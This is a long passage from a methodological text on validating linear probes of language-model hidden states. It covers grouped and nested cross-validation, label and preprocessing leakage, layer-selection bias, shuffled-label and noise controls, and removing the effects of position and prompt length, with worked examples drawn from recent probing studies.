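6. Repeat from step 2 for each outer fold. Every attempt now has one out-of-fold score, from a probe that never saw its task.

The pipeline includes the standardisation. For each coordinate j of the hidden state, the probe reads

z_j = (h_j − μ_j)/s_j,

with the mean μ_j and standard deviation s_j computed on training rows only. Principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the coordinates by the few directions along which the data vary most, also takes its directions from the training rows. If a study removes the effect of position, it fits that model in the same place.

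Step 3 needs a selection criterion. Pooled AUROC favours layers that encode task difficulty, so a researcher who wants a probe that distinguishes between attempts at the same task should use within-task AUROC on the inner folds, provided those folds contain enough tasks with both positive and negative labels.

Scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, has three splitters for the outer folds. GroupKFold distributes whole groups over K folds. StratifiedGroupKFold also tries to give every fold the same share of successes, which may be impossible when groups are large. LeaveOneGroupOut makes a separate fold of each group. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, compare these schemes and count the model fits that nesting needs:

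K_outer × (K_inner × number of combinations + 1).

Ten layers, three token positions and five penalties make 150 combinations. With five outer and three inner folds, the search requires 2,255 fits, including one refit per outer fold, which takes little compute for a linear probe. Holding out each of 500 tasks in turn in the outer loop would require 225,500 fits.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses five outer and three inner folds and repeats the procedure three times. Within each repetition, it computes the AUROC difference between a baseline and a model with hidden states, then averages the differences. For confidence intervals, it resamples whole prompts with all their responses, because responses to one prompt are not independent. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about brain recordings, where 600 segments from 30 people are only 30 independent units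 if the claim concerns new people. Similarly, ten attempts at each of 500 tasks are 500 units for a claim about new tasks. Repeating a random row split many times does not help, because the scores still measure performance on new attempts at tasks that also appear in the training data.

Small groups can leave a fold without enough data to fit a probe. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) splits 96 agent tasks into five folds and fits separate probes for different steps of a task. Where a step has too few training tasks, or only one class of label, the study instead uses a probe trained on all steps. This probe is also trained only on the current fold's training tasks, so no information leaks from the held-out tasks.

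### Which group to hold out

Baygin and colleagues recommend deciding first what will be new when the model is in use, and holding that out.

| Held-out unit | What the training data may still contain | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | other attempts at the same task | new attempts at known tasks |
| Task or question | other tasks about the same person, document or code repository | new tasks from familiar sources |
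| Person, document or repository | other sources that follow the same template or rule | new sources |
| Template, rule or type of error | other templates, rules or error types from the same benchmark | new kinds of task |
| Benchmark | other benchmarks | a new collection of tasks |

The first row describes a legitimate use. A company whose agent runs the same 50 jobs every night may want a monitor for just those jobs, and can then use past records of them. But the baseline for that monitor is a table of the jobs' past success rates, so a high pooled AUROC does not show that the company needs a probe.

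For most claims about confidence or value, the data should at least be split by task, and sometimes by a larger unit. Activations can reveal which code repository a task comes from, so a probe tested on new tasks from repositories seen in training can still score better by using differences in success rate between repositories. Holding out whole repositories prevents this but leaves fewer independent groups, which widens the uncertainty intervals.

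When several models attempt the same tasks, all the models' attempts at a given task should go in the same fold, because one model's failures on a task carry information about how hard it is for the others. The tool-error study groups records by task across all steps and experimental conditions, and uses the same fold assignment for all three of its models.

A grouped split does not work when the probe has to predict the group itself. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, hold out whole speakers for almost all their probes of speech recordings. The exception is the probe that identifies the speaker, because a classifier cannot name a speaker missing from its training labels. For the same reason, a researcher testing how well hidden states identify the *task* has to split the attempts within tasks.

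Group labels can also be wrong. One of Kirin's probes picked the best of several candidate answers. In its dataset, the identifiers of 195 maths items came from row numbers that repeated across parts of the source data, so items with the same identifier ended up on both sides of the split. On a split without them, the probe's accuracy fell from 0.669 to 0.627, although 0.006 to 0.008 of the drop came from a change in how he scored ties.

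### How much the split changes the score

Published comparisons range from almost no difference to about 20 points of AUROC. One of the largest differences comes from ScientistQA, a benchmark in which a model chooses which of two scientists fits a description. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained two detectors to predict whether the model's answer was correct. One reads the hidden states of a middle layer. The other blanks out short phrases of the prompt, measures how the model's preference between the two candidates changes, and adds a compressed summary of the hidden states. ScientistQA contains several questions about the same person, so a random split puts the same people in both the training and test sets, even though no question appears twice.

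For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, replacing a split by person with a random one raised the hidden-state detector's AUROC from 0.730 to 0.904 on questions where the model had demonstrably learned the relevant facts, and from 0.646 to 0.810 on the full benchmark. The phrase-blanking detector's AUROC rose by only 0.006 and 0.025. On the first set of questions, the random split shrank the gap between the detectors from about 0.18 to about 0.01, so they appear to work about equally well.

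The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. The table gives gains of 14 to 22 points for the hidden-state detector and 1 to 5 for the other, but it includes two models for which the text says this comparison was never completed. As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, the protocols also differ in that the grouped figures come from five-fold out-of-fold scores and the random ones from single held-out sets. This difference probably does not explain a gap of 14 points or more, because neither protocol trains on more than about 80% of the data.

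Other studies find much smaller effects. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) probes for wrong answers to 1,138 financial questions about 278 documents, and reports that splitting the questions randomly inflates AUROC by up to 0.03. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a model's chain of reasoning and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore the error, correct it or follow it to a wrong answer. Ignoring the grouping by question changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Errors in the labels affected accuracy far more. Their first labelling rule relied partly on keywords that also appeared in the text they had inserted. Replacing that rule with a language model's judgements lowered the same probe's accuracy from 99.9% to 75.0%.

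*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a solution contains a planted error. Keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in each of five models, and the grouped figure was slightly higher in three of them. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audits detectors that flag breaches of written rules, using data in which 68% of test cases share a source rule with the training set. Restricting the test to unseen rules barely changed the AUROC. The two values are 0.962 and 0.956, though the paper does not make clear which is which.

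Differences in what the probes predict and how flexible they are probably account for much of this range. A lookup table helps only if the label differs systematically between groups. A language model may be reliably wrong about one scientist and right about another, so recognising the scientist helps predict the label. Recognising a problem helps little if it comes in both correct and corrupted versions. The probe must also be flexible enough to store the table. Jia and Mu compressed 10,752 coordinates to 128, far too few to give each of thousands of questions its own score. The detector of Sadhu and colleagues is just the difference between two class averages, so it has little capacity to memorise rules. A leak can also add little to a probe that is already almost perfect, as in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*.

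A confidence probe with thousands of coordinates, a few hundred tasks and success rates from 0 to 1 has none of these protections. Grouping by task could therefore change its results, even though it made no difference for a probe with another label.

### Leaks with and without labels

Standardising all the data before splitting also leaks information, because the test rows help set the mean and standard deviation, but it doesn't leak labels. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) compared this leak's effect with those of other mistakes, using eight datasets, three kinds of classifier and five random splits. Sharma paired every leaking run with a clean run on the same split.

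| Mistake | Average change in AUROC, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding categories by their average label, test labels included | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |
| Choosing features on all labels | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Copying 20% of the test rows into training | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Scaling on all rows | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling missing values with medians of all rows | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |

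Sharma's category variable was random and unrelated to the outcome, but the encoding still leaked the label because each row's own label contributed to its category's average. For logistic regression, the inflation was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 points with about fifty. Including an attempt in its own task's success rate leaks its label in the same way, with the task as the category.

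The near-zero effect of scaling should carry over to standardised hidden states in most cases, though the benchmark does not prove this. Its datasets have between 4 and 150 features before the experiments add any, it samples rows at random rather than by group, and it does not test PCA. Sharma also cites theoretical work by Moscovich and Rosset in which preprocessing without labels can bias the estimate in either direction. Fitting the scaler and the PCA inside the fold takes almost no extra effort, so there is little reason to assume the leak is harmless.

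Feature selection is probably more dangerous for hidden states than these averages suggest. With 500 attempts, half of them successful, and 2,048 coordinates of pure noise, the AUROC of one coordinate varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.026. The best of the 2,048 lies about 3.4 standard deviations above the average, at 0.59. Averaging the 25 best, with each one's sign chosen to match the labels, gives an AUROC of roughly 0.8. If the researcher selects these coordinates on all the data and then cross-validates, the AUROC stays near 0.8 because the selection relied partly on chance correlations in the test rows.

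Stacking, in which a second model combines the probe's score with other predictors, can cause leakage that is harder to notice. Suppose fold A is the test fold and the second model trains on out-of-fold scores from fold B. The probe that produced B's scores was trained on every other fold, including A, so A's labels influenced the second model's inputs. Kirin states that one of his analyses has this flaw and is therefore not fully nested. *Confidently Wrong* avoids it by running another cross-validation within each training fold to produce the scores for the second model.

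### Why the best layer's score is too high

Many papers compute out-of-fold scores at every layer and report the layer with the highest AUROC. That maximum is biased upward even if each layer's score is unbiased, because the researcher used the test labels to choose the layer, and its score is highest partly by chance. Sharma traces the general result to Varma and Simon, who showed that a cross-validation score overestimates performance if it was also used to tune the classifier.

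The size of the bias depends on how noisy the scores are and how strongly their errors are correlated across layers. Suppose 40 layers are equally good and each estimated AUROC has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest estimate would exceed the true value by about 0.043 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the errors are strongly correlated, and with a correlation of 0.9 the excess falls to about 0.014. Searching over token positions, penalties and pooling methods increases it again. The bias is small compared with the leak in ScientistQA, but it is comparable to many of the gains that papers report for hidden states over a baseline.

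Inner folds remove this bias from the reported score. With enough data, a fixed split also removes it and is simpler. Sadhu and colleagues use 40% of the pairs in each domain to find the detector's direction, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and the last 20% for a single test. They also score random directions that go through the same selection steps. In a comparison of seven benchmarks, these random directions reached AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.71. On the benchmark where they reached 0.71, the real detector scored 0.95, which is clearly better, but by a much smaller margin than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest. On another benchmark, random directions reached 0.53 and the detector only 0.63.

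A study of where in the network information becomes readable doesn't need to name a single best layer. Rahul and colleagues report the range of layers that reach at least 95% of the peak score, and the earliest layer within one standard error of the peak. They also draw the folds once, before looping over the layers, so differences between layers cannot come from different test rows.

### Scores from different folds

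Each outer fold has its own probe, with its own weights, offset and perhaps layer. But a pooled AUROC also compares successes scored by one probe with failures scored by another. If one probe gives systematically higher scores, some of these comparisons reflect differences between the probes rather than between the attempts.

Holding out tasks creates such a difference even when the hidden states contain no information. Logistic regression on useless inputs returns the average success rate of its training data. Let T tasks have equally many attempts, with success rate p_u on task u and average rate p̄. If each task is its own fold, every attempt at task u gets the score

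(T·p̄ − p_u)/(T − 1).

The higher a task's success rate, the lower its score, because leaving out an easy task lowers the average success rate of the rest. With 250 easy and 250 hard tasks like the Django pair, easy attempts score 0.4992 and hard ones 0.5008. The gap is only 0.0016, but it puts most pairs of successful and failed attempts in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.10.

With five folds of 100 random tasks each, the folds' success rates differ much less, and the same useless probe would average an AUROC of about 0.46. Stratifying the folds brings this closer to 0.5. An informative probe is affected less because the real differences between its scores are larger than these offsets, but it can still lose accuracy if the folds end up with different layers or penalties and so produce scores on different scales. Computing AUROC within each fold and averaging the results avoids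 comparing scores from different probes, but it requires many tasks in every fold.

If all attempts at a task share a fold, adding a constant to all of that fold's scores or stretching them doesn't change within-task AUROC. The same probe scores both attempts in every pair, so their order stays the same. In the example above, the useless probe has a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Base-rate offsets are worth ruling out whenever a held-out AUROC is far below 0.5. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained probes to tell whether the output of one tool call in an agent's run supplies an input to a later call. They held out one of 105 runs at a time and pooled the scores. A probe on the token embeddings, before the first layer, had an AUROC of 0.205. They conclude that the embeddings carry information and that the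 probe fitted it with the sign reversed. Flipping the sign would give an AUROC of 0.795. Base-rate offsets are an unlikely explanation, since Sun and Kazakov weighted the two classes equally in training and the same probe on a randomly initialised model scored 0.533. But flipping the sign after seeing the test labels uses the test data, so 0.795 does not show that such a probe would work on new runs.

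### Checking the pipeline with known answers

A pipeline with many steps can leak in ways nobody expected, so researchers test it on data where they know the right result.

Shuffling the labels is the most common check. Sun and Kazakov repeated their whole procedure with 500 random permutations and got an average AUROC of 0.491 and a maximum of 0.565, against 0.869 for the real labels. They report p < 0.0001, but 500 permutations alone can support only about p = 0.002. A single permutation is not enough. Kirin ran one shuffled fit for each of four combinations of layer and loop, and got accuracies of 33.1% to 42.1% on a task where picking a random candidate succeeds 28.2% of the time. If good answers differ from bad ones along a strong direction, a probe fitted to random labels may by chance point partly along that direction or partly against it, so only the average over many permutations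 settles near chance.

The usual permutation test, which shuffles labels row by row, cannot detect a leaking random split. It gives every task about the same average label, so a probe gains nothing useful from seeing other attempts at the same task in training. To test the split, the researcher should exchange labels between tasks as blocks, so that all ten outcomes of one task go to another task with ten attempts. This is Hewitt and Liang's control task with tasks in place of words. Attempts at the same task keep their similar labels, but the labels no longer have anything to do with the task's content. The lookup-table probe from the Django example would still reach 0.82 on the exchanged labels under a random row split, whereas the average under a grouped split should be close to 0.5, apart from fold offsets.

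Replacing the hidden states with Gaussian noise tests every step after extraction. Independent noise for each attempt reveals feature selection done outside the folds, which would produce the 0.8 calculated above. Noise that is nearly the same for all attempts at a task reveals a leaking split. Another control runs the real text through an untrained network. *Confidently Wrong* found that a probe on a randomly initialised copy of its model still reached 0.625, though shuffled labels gave about 0.5 as expected. Even random weights preserve some information about the words in the question, so the 0.625 does not indicate a leak, and the paper compares its probes with 0.63 instead of 0.5.

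These are all negative controls, and a pipeline that destroyed every signal would pass them. A positive control adds a signal of known strength. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, where a language model scores texts against many criteria. They mix in constructed criteria with checkable answers, such as the number of question marks, and rescore any batch in which the model gets them wrong.

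For a probe, the researcher can add a coordinate equal to the outcome, 0 or 1, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Used alone, it has an AUROC of

Φ(1/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 this is 0.76, and because the noise is independent for every attempt, the within-task AUROC should be 0.76 as well. A second planted coordinate that contains only the task's success rate should raise the pooled AUROC and leave the within-task value at 0.5. If the pipeline misses the first coordinate, the PCA is a likely culprit. One standardised coordinate among 2,048 accounts for a tiny part of the total variance, so a PCA that keeps 50 components may discard it, and may also discard a real signal that is equally faint.

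### Difficulty on tasks the probe has never seen

A pipeline can pass all of these checks and still produce a probe that detects only task difficulty. Holding out tasks prevents the probe from memorising the outcomes of test tasks, but hard tasks share features that it can learn from the training tasks and recognise in new ones. The probe that predicted success at programming tasks from the prompt alone had to rely on such features, because each task had only one attempt and no other attempts at a test task could leak into the training set.

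Kirin found something similar after correcting his splits. He used 1,164 new logic questions and kept every test question out of the probe's training data. The probe's input came from the first 48 tokens of reasoning. A baseline that combined the model's confidence in its own tokens with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe. Adding the hidden states to that baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the confidence interval included zero.

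In the example with 250 easy and 250 hard tasks, suppose the hard issues are all longer than the easy ones. Under stratified grouped folds, a probe can learn from the training tasks that long issues usually end in failure. On unseen tasks, it would have a pooled AUROC of 0.90 and a within-task AUROC of 0.5. Its pooled AUROC would be higher than the 0.82 of the lookup table under the leaking split.

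## Removing the effect of prefix length and position

Holding out whole tasks does not stop a probe from using position, because every task has a first step, a second step and so on. If labels tend to be higher later in the text, a probe can learn this from the training tasks and score well on the held-out ones, even if it detects nothing about how an attempt is going.

### A step counter that looks like a value probe

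Suppose a researcher labels each prefix of many ten-step attempts with its value. The average label rises evenly from 0.2 at the first step to 0.9 at the tenth, and attempts vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.05. If one coordinate of the hidden state encodes the step number, a probe that uses only this coordinate explains 95% of the variance in the labels, because the trend contributes a variance of 0.050 and the differences between attempts only 0.0025. But the probe gives every attempt the same score at a given step, so it can't help the researcher decide which attempt to abandon.

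Correct value labels cannot rise like this on average if the researcher keeps every attempt at a task, because their average then stays at the task's success rate, V(s_0). The trend appears if the researcher keeps only the successful attempts, whose average value at step t is

E[V(s_t) | success] = V(s_0) + Var(V(s_t)) / V(s_0).

If the success rate is 0.2, then by the time the variance of the values has grown to 0.14, the average value has risen to 0.9 for successful attempts and fallen to 0.025 for failed ones. The average over all attempts is still 0.2. Labels can also drift because some attempts finish early and drop out, continuations run out of tokens, or the label is defined in terms of time.

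### Slow drift in neurons, and a clock as the label

Neuroscientists met this problem when they looked for neurons that represent value. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) re-examined studies that recorded neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, while a subject learned to prefer the more rewarding of several actions. The paper showed that even weak correlations over time in a neuron's activity can make it appear to represent an action's value.

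During learning, the value of an action changes slowly from trial to trial. A neuron's activity can also drift, for unrelated reasons. Two slowly changing series often rise or fall together by chance, which statisticians call a nonsense correlation. If two series each consist of 100 independent values, the correlation between them has a standard deviation of 0.10. If both are random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, the standard deviation is about 0.49, regardless of their length. Many of these correlations will therefore appear significant in a test that assumes independent values.

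Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing probes on new attempts, since a drift peculiar to one attempt will not recur in the next. Position recurs in every attempt, so cross-validation does not remove its correlation with the labels. As with a leaking split, shuffling the labels row by row does not reveal the problem, so a better check is to swap whole label sequences between attempts of the same length. In the ten-step example, the step counter would still explain 95% of the variance after the swap, which shows that its score does not depend on the particular attempt.

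In some studies, the label is itself a function of time. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, probed a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Their label for time t in a demonstration of length T is

τ = 1 − t/T,

so it falls steadily from 1 to 0. A linear probe on an early layer predicted it with an R² of 0.95. A clock could come close to this. If the durations of the demonstrations varied around their average with a standard deviation of 10%, elapsed time alone would give an R² of about 0.96, and with 20% it would give about 0.84.

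Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe by changing one noun in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "apple", while leaving the images unchanged. The robot had made no progress on the new instruction, but the probe's output barely changed. They then trained a probe at a deeper layer and included examples with altered instructions, labelled as no progress. This probe responded to the change, but its R² on the original instructions was only 0.33. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their label conflates elapsed time with completion.

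But their probe tracks more than elapsed time. They used it to detect when distorted images had stalled the robot, by subtracting the progress expected from elapsed time from the progress the probe predicted. If the probe tracked only elapsed time, the difference would always be zero and the AUROC would be 0.5. The detector reached 0.851 for whole episodes on held-out tasks. The distortions may have shifted the probe's output directly rather than by stalling the robot, but in either case the output depended on the scene as well as the time.

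### How to detrend

Detrending subtracts the part of a variable that position predicts. For hidden states, the procedure within each fold, inner folds included, is:

1. Choose a measure of position that is known when the probe makes its prediction, such as the number of tokens or steps so far.
2. On the training tasks only, regress each coordinate h_j of the hidden state on position t, which gives a fitted curve g_j(t).
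3. Subtract the curve from that coordinate in both the training and the test rows: h̃_j = h_j − g_j(t).
4. Standardise the results, apply PCA if the pipeline includes it, and fit the probe.

The fitted curve can be a straight line, a + bt, which has only two parameters per coordinate but cannot fit a bend. A logarithmic curve, a + b log t, suits quantities that change quickly at first and slowly later. A spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, can follow more complicated shapes. The most flexible choice is the average of the training rows at each position. It removes any trend in the average but needs many rows per position, and late positions have few. An average of 20 rows adds noise equal to 5% of the coordinate's variance at that position, so researchers may need to group neighbouring positions into bins.

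A researcher can also detrend the labels or the probe's scores, but the results differ. In linear regression, a probe fitted to detrended activations gets the same weights as one fitted to the original activations with the functions of position used for detrending added as predictors. This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, and it also holds for ridge regression if the penalty does not apply to the position terms. Detrending the labels as well does not change these weights.

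Detrending only the labels changes the probe's weights. In the ten-step example, a probe might read a single coordinate equal to the trend plus the attempt's own deviation from it. Subtracting the trend from the label leaves only the deviation to predict. But most of the coordinate's variance still comes from the trend, so the probe gets a weight of just 0.048. Its scores still mostly follow the step number and explain about 5% of the variance in the deviations. If the researcher detrends the activations instead, the coordinate becomes the deviation and predicts it perfectly.

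Detrending only the scores does not change the weights the probe has already learned. Suppose one coordinate now equals the trend plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another equals the attempt's deviation. A probe trained on the original labels gives the first coordinate a weight of 0.83, because that coordinate predicts the trend well. Subtracting the average score at each step removes the trend but leaves the noise, so the scores have a correlation of only 0.51 with the deviations. If the activations were detrended before training, the probe would give the noisy coordinate no weight and the correlation would be 1.

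| What the researcher detrends | What this removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | the fitted trend in every coordinate | bends that the fitted curve misses |
| Labels | the reward for predicting the trend | scores that still follow position |
| Scores | differences in average score between positions | noise from coordinates the probe used to predict position |

A yes/no label is no longer 0 or 1 after detrending, so ordinary logistic regression cannot use it. The simplest solution is to detrend only the activations.

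### Prompt length and code correctness

The same method removes the effect of prompt length. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, reports an earlier version of the study of 444 programming tasks in which a probe at the last prompt token predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass. Harder problems tend to have longer specifications, so the probe could have been using length. Di Cicco regressed each of the 2,560 coordinates on the number of prompt tokens, using only the training fold, and subtracted the fitted line. The later version, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gives lower figures throughout:

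| AUROC | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Original hidden states | 0.931 | 0.881 |
| Hidden states with prompt length removed | 0.911 | 0.842 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.754 | 0.657 |

In both versions, removing length lowers the probe's AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04 and leaves it far above the length-only baseline, so prompt length explains little of the probe's success. The remaining AUROC of 0.842, like the original 0.881, reflects the model and the task rather than the particular attempt.

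The length-only baseline was also higher in the earlier version, by about 0.10. It uses no hidden states, so the choice of layer or the PCA cannot explain the difference, and the layer in the earlier version was chosen with nested cross-validation. Since the number of tasks is the same, the labels probably changed, which would help explain why the earlier figures were higher.

The earlier labels depended heavily on a limit of 768 generated tokens. Di Cicco's counts imply that 374 first attempts failed and that at least 138 of these had hit the limit. Over a third of the failures may reflect how much the model wrote rather than whether it could solve the problem. Long specifications could lead to long answers, which would make prompt length a better predictor of such failures. A change in the limit or in how the study treats truncated answers would fit the pattern, though these counts alone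 are not proof.

The earlier version also reports a result that did not hold after adjustment. When the model's first attempt failed, Di Cicco gave it the failed code and the error message and asked for a repair. He measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt shifted between the two attempts, and compared the average shift for 128 successful repairs with that for 108 failed ones. The difference had a length of 9.76, while the largest value from 1,000 random shuffles of the labels was 6.58. But three measured features of the repair prompts also differed between the groups, and removing their effect eliminated nearly all of the difference. The shuffle test had shown only that the two groups differed, and they would also differ if the prompts alone were responsible.

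### What a straight line leaves behind

Linear detrending is enough to keep a linear probe from using the position trend if the average label changes linearly with position, because the detrended coordinates are then uncorrelated with the label's trend in the training data. If the label's trend is curved, a probe can still use a coordinate that curves similarly.

Suppose the label in the ten-step example rises from 0.2 to 0.9 in proportion to log t, and one coordinate of the hidden state equals log t. A straight line explains 91% of that coordinate's variance over the ten steps. The other 9% remains after detrending and predicts 9% of the variance in the label's trend. That amounts to a variance of 0.0042, more than the 0.0025 that comes from real differences between attempts. The problem is worse over thousands of token positions, where a straight line leaves about 25% of the variance of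 log t unexplained.

Di Cicco checked whether more flexible models could predict correctness better from prompt length. A random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network had AUROCs of 0.735 to 0.753, compared with 0.754 for logistic regression. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the tasks, so the flexible models could have done better only if the pass rate rose over some lengths and fell over others. The result suggests that the pass rate changes in one direction with length, but the relationship could still be curved. A more direct test would try to predict functions of length, such as its logarithm or whether it falls in the middle third, from the detrended hidden states of new tasks.

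Correcting for length can reverse a result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) study the path that hidden states trace as a model writes. They define directness as the distance from start to end divided by the path's total length. For a random walk of N steps, the distance from start to end grows like √N and the path's length like N, so directness falls like 1/√N. A walk of 400 steps is about half as direct as one of 100, even though both follow the same rule.

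Models write more on hard problems, which makes their paths look less direct unless length is corrected for. Gjølbye and colleagues regressed directness on log N, where N is the length of the solution, and correlated the residuals with problem difficulty. After this correction, harder problems in programming, mathematics and logic had more direct paths, reversing the original relationship. In programming, the median correlation was +0.41 for models trained to reason and −0.04 for comparable models without that training. Because the random-walk argument predicts that directness scales as 1/√N rather than linearly with log N, they also consider a 1/√N correction and comparisons between solutions of similar length.

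### Matched positions, length baselines and control labels

Comparing only prefixes at the same position avoids the need to choose a curve for the trend. Whatever the trend's shape, a predictor that only counts steps then has an AUROC of 0.5, as an attempt-blind predictor does within a task. Subtracting the average score at each position does not change an AUROC computed this way. Matching by position requires both successes and failures at each position, and it does not control for differences in task difficulty.

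A length-only baseline is easier to add. It predicts the label from a few functions of position, using the same folds as the probe, and shows how accurate predictions can be without the text. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used token position, its logarithm and the number of turns, and this baseline had a higher pooled AUROC than their probe. Even when a probe beats the baseline, part of its score may come from length, so the researcher can also test whether adding the hidden states to the baseline improves its predictions.

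Position-matched control labels extend Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to long texts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applies them to two models on 25 benchmarks. The study takes a hidden state from a model's written reasoning and inserts it into a run in which the model must answer immediately. The label records whether the model then answers correctly. Inserting states from early in the reasoning produces correct answers more often than inserting later ones, so a probe could predict the label better than chance from position alone.

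One control assigns a random label to each position and gives it to every state there. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the position. The other control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, within each fold. This keeps the success rate at every position but breaks the link between a label and its own state. The AUROCs, averaged over the 25 benchmarks, are:

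| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Selectivity, here a difference in AUROC, is 0.284 and 0.263 for the within-position shuffle. The shuffle measures the contribution of position better than random labels do, because it preserves the actual trend in success rates. Random labels jump from one position to the next, and a linear probe fits such jumps less easily than a smooth trend. But random labels are also noise-free, since every state at a position has the same label, so the two controls are not directly comparable. Both show that the probes can recognise position to some extent, and the shuffle shows that the real trend in success rates raises AUROC only about 0.03 to 0.05 above chance.

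A probe can still be selective because it detects question difficulty. Shuffling labels among the states at one position also separates the labels from their questions. A probe that recognised easy questions, on which many inserted states succeed, would predict the real labels well and lose that advantage on the shuffled ones.

### Checkpoints that depend on how the attempt ends

Even a carefully detrended probe can use information from the future if a run's final length determines where its prefix stops, as when researchers read every run at the same fraction of its length. Suppose successful runs last 20 turns and failed runs last 40. At the 25% mark, the prefixes contain 5 and 10 turns, so counting the turns separates successes from failures perfectly. Nobody could use this turn count to predict success during a run, because finding the 25% mark requires knowing when the run will end.

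Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured the effect with Automata, a published monitor that predicts failure from a simplified record of an agent's actions. Their reconstruction of it had an AUROC of 0.630 at 25% of the final length. With a similar amount of the run available, the AUROC was 0.566 at a fixed turn and 0.571 at a fixed number of tokens. Final length alone reached 0.614, so most of the 25% checkpoint's apparent advantage probably came from length. The prefix is always a quarter of the run, so subtracting the effect of prefix length would remove this cue. The checkpoint still couldn't be located during a run, because the final length isn't known until the run ends.

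Where the text is cut can also depend on the label. In an experiment on school arithmetic, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried to end the text before the answer by cutting each solution at the final-answer marker or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came earlier. But that number also determined whether the answer was labeled correct. Solutions that reached the right number tended to be cut there, while those that never mentioned it continued to the marker. The probe could therefore use where the text ended to predict the label.

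Surface features had an AUROC of 0.731 in this experiment, and adding the hidden states raised it to 0.797. Three measures of length alone reached 0.687. The cut could have inflated all of these numbers. When Kirin later repeated the protocol on 600 other problems, he found that many labels also depended on the token limit: 60.6% of answers counted as correct with up to 224 new tokens, while 94.2% of the answers his program could parse were correct with up to 448. The original probe may have been predicting whether a solution would fit within 224 tokens.

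Kirin also found that cutting answers off at the final-answer marker can be too late. On the logic questions, 56% of the parseable answers had already stated the correct conclusion before the marker. His later tests use a fixed number of tokens and exclude answers that have already stated a conclusion by then. This fixes the leak but selects answers by when they state a conclusion, and that timing can differ between correct and incorrect answers to the same question.

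A similar choice is whether to count unfinished attempts as failures or exclude them. Counting them as failures makes the label partly a measure of length, while excluding them removes the longest attempts. Kirin excluded about a quarter of his sampled logic answers, which had no parseable result, usually because the model had run out of tokens on deeper proofs. Raising the token limit reduces both problems.

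### Attempts that drop out

Fixed checkpoints avoid these leaks, but only the longer attempts reach the late ones. Of the 80,036 coding runs in the SWE-agent collection, 79,929 reach a second turn, 63,657 a tenth and 35,554 a twentieth. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a within-task AUROC of 0.517 after two turns, 0.599 after ten and 0.653 after twenty. It may rise because the text becomes more informative, or because the remaining runs are easier to tell apart.

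To separate these explanations, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues evaluated the same 63,657 runs at every checkpoint up to the tenth turn. Within-task AUROC still rose, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so dropout does not explain the increase over that range. The comparison does not cover the period between the tenth and twentieth turns, when nearly half of the remaining runs drop out.

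A fixed cohort works for comparing checkpoints but not for estimating how a monitor would perform at the first turn, when nobody yet knows which runs will reach the tenth. Estimating performance in use requires all the runs still active at the checkpoint.

Limited computing power can also cause selection. For the hidden-state probes on one of their two open models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues excluded every run of more than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the number of mixed tasks from 203 to 142. Truncating long runs would have kept more of them, but the prefix would then have depended on the final length. The exclusion prevents this leak, but the result applies only to shorter runs.

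### When detrending leaks

Detrending can introduce a leak. Suppose each position has only two prefixes, one from a successful attempt and one from a failed attempt. If the researcher subtracts the average of both before splitting the data, the two detrended activations become exact opposites, which recreates the leak that Kirin found in his mirrored pairs. The researcher can prevent this by computing the averages from the training tasks alone.

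Even when the researcher detrends inside the folds, detrending can also add position information to a feature that had none, and more flexible probes can use it. For example, a feature that is randomly 0 or 1, independent of position, will almost never have a fitted slope of exactly zero in a finite sample. Subtracting the fitted line turns each 0 or 1 into a number that depends on position, and a decision tree can recover the position from that number.

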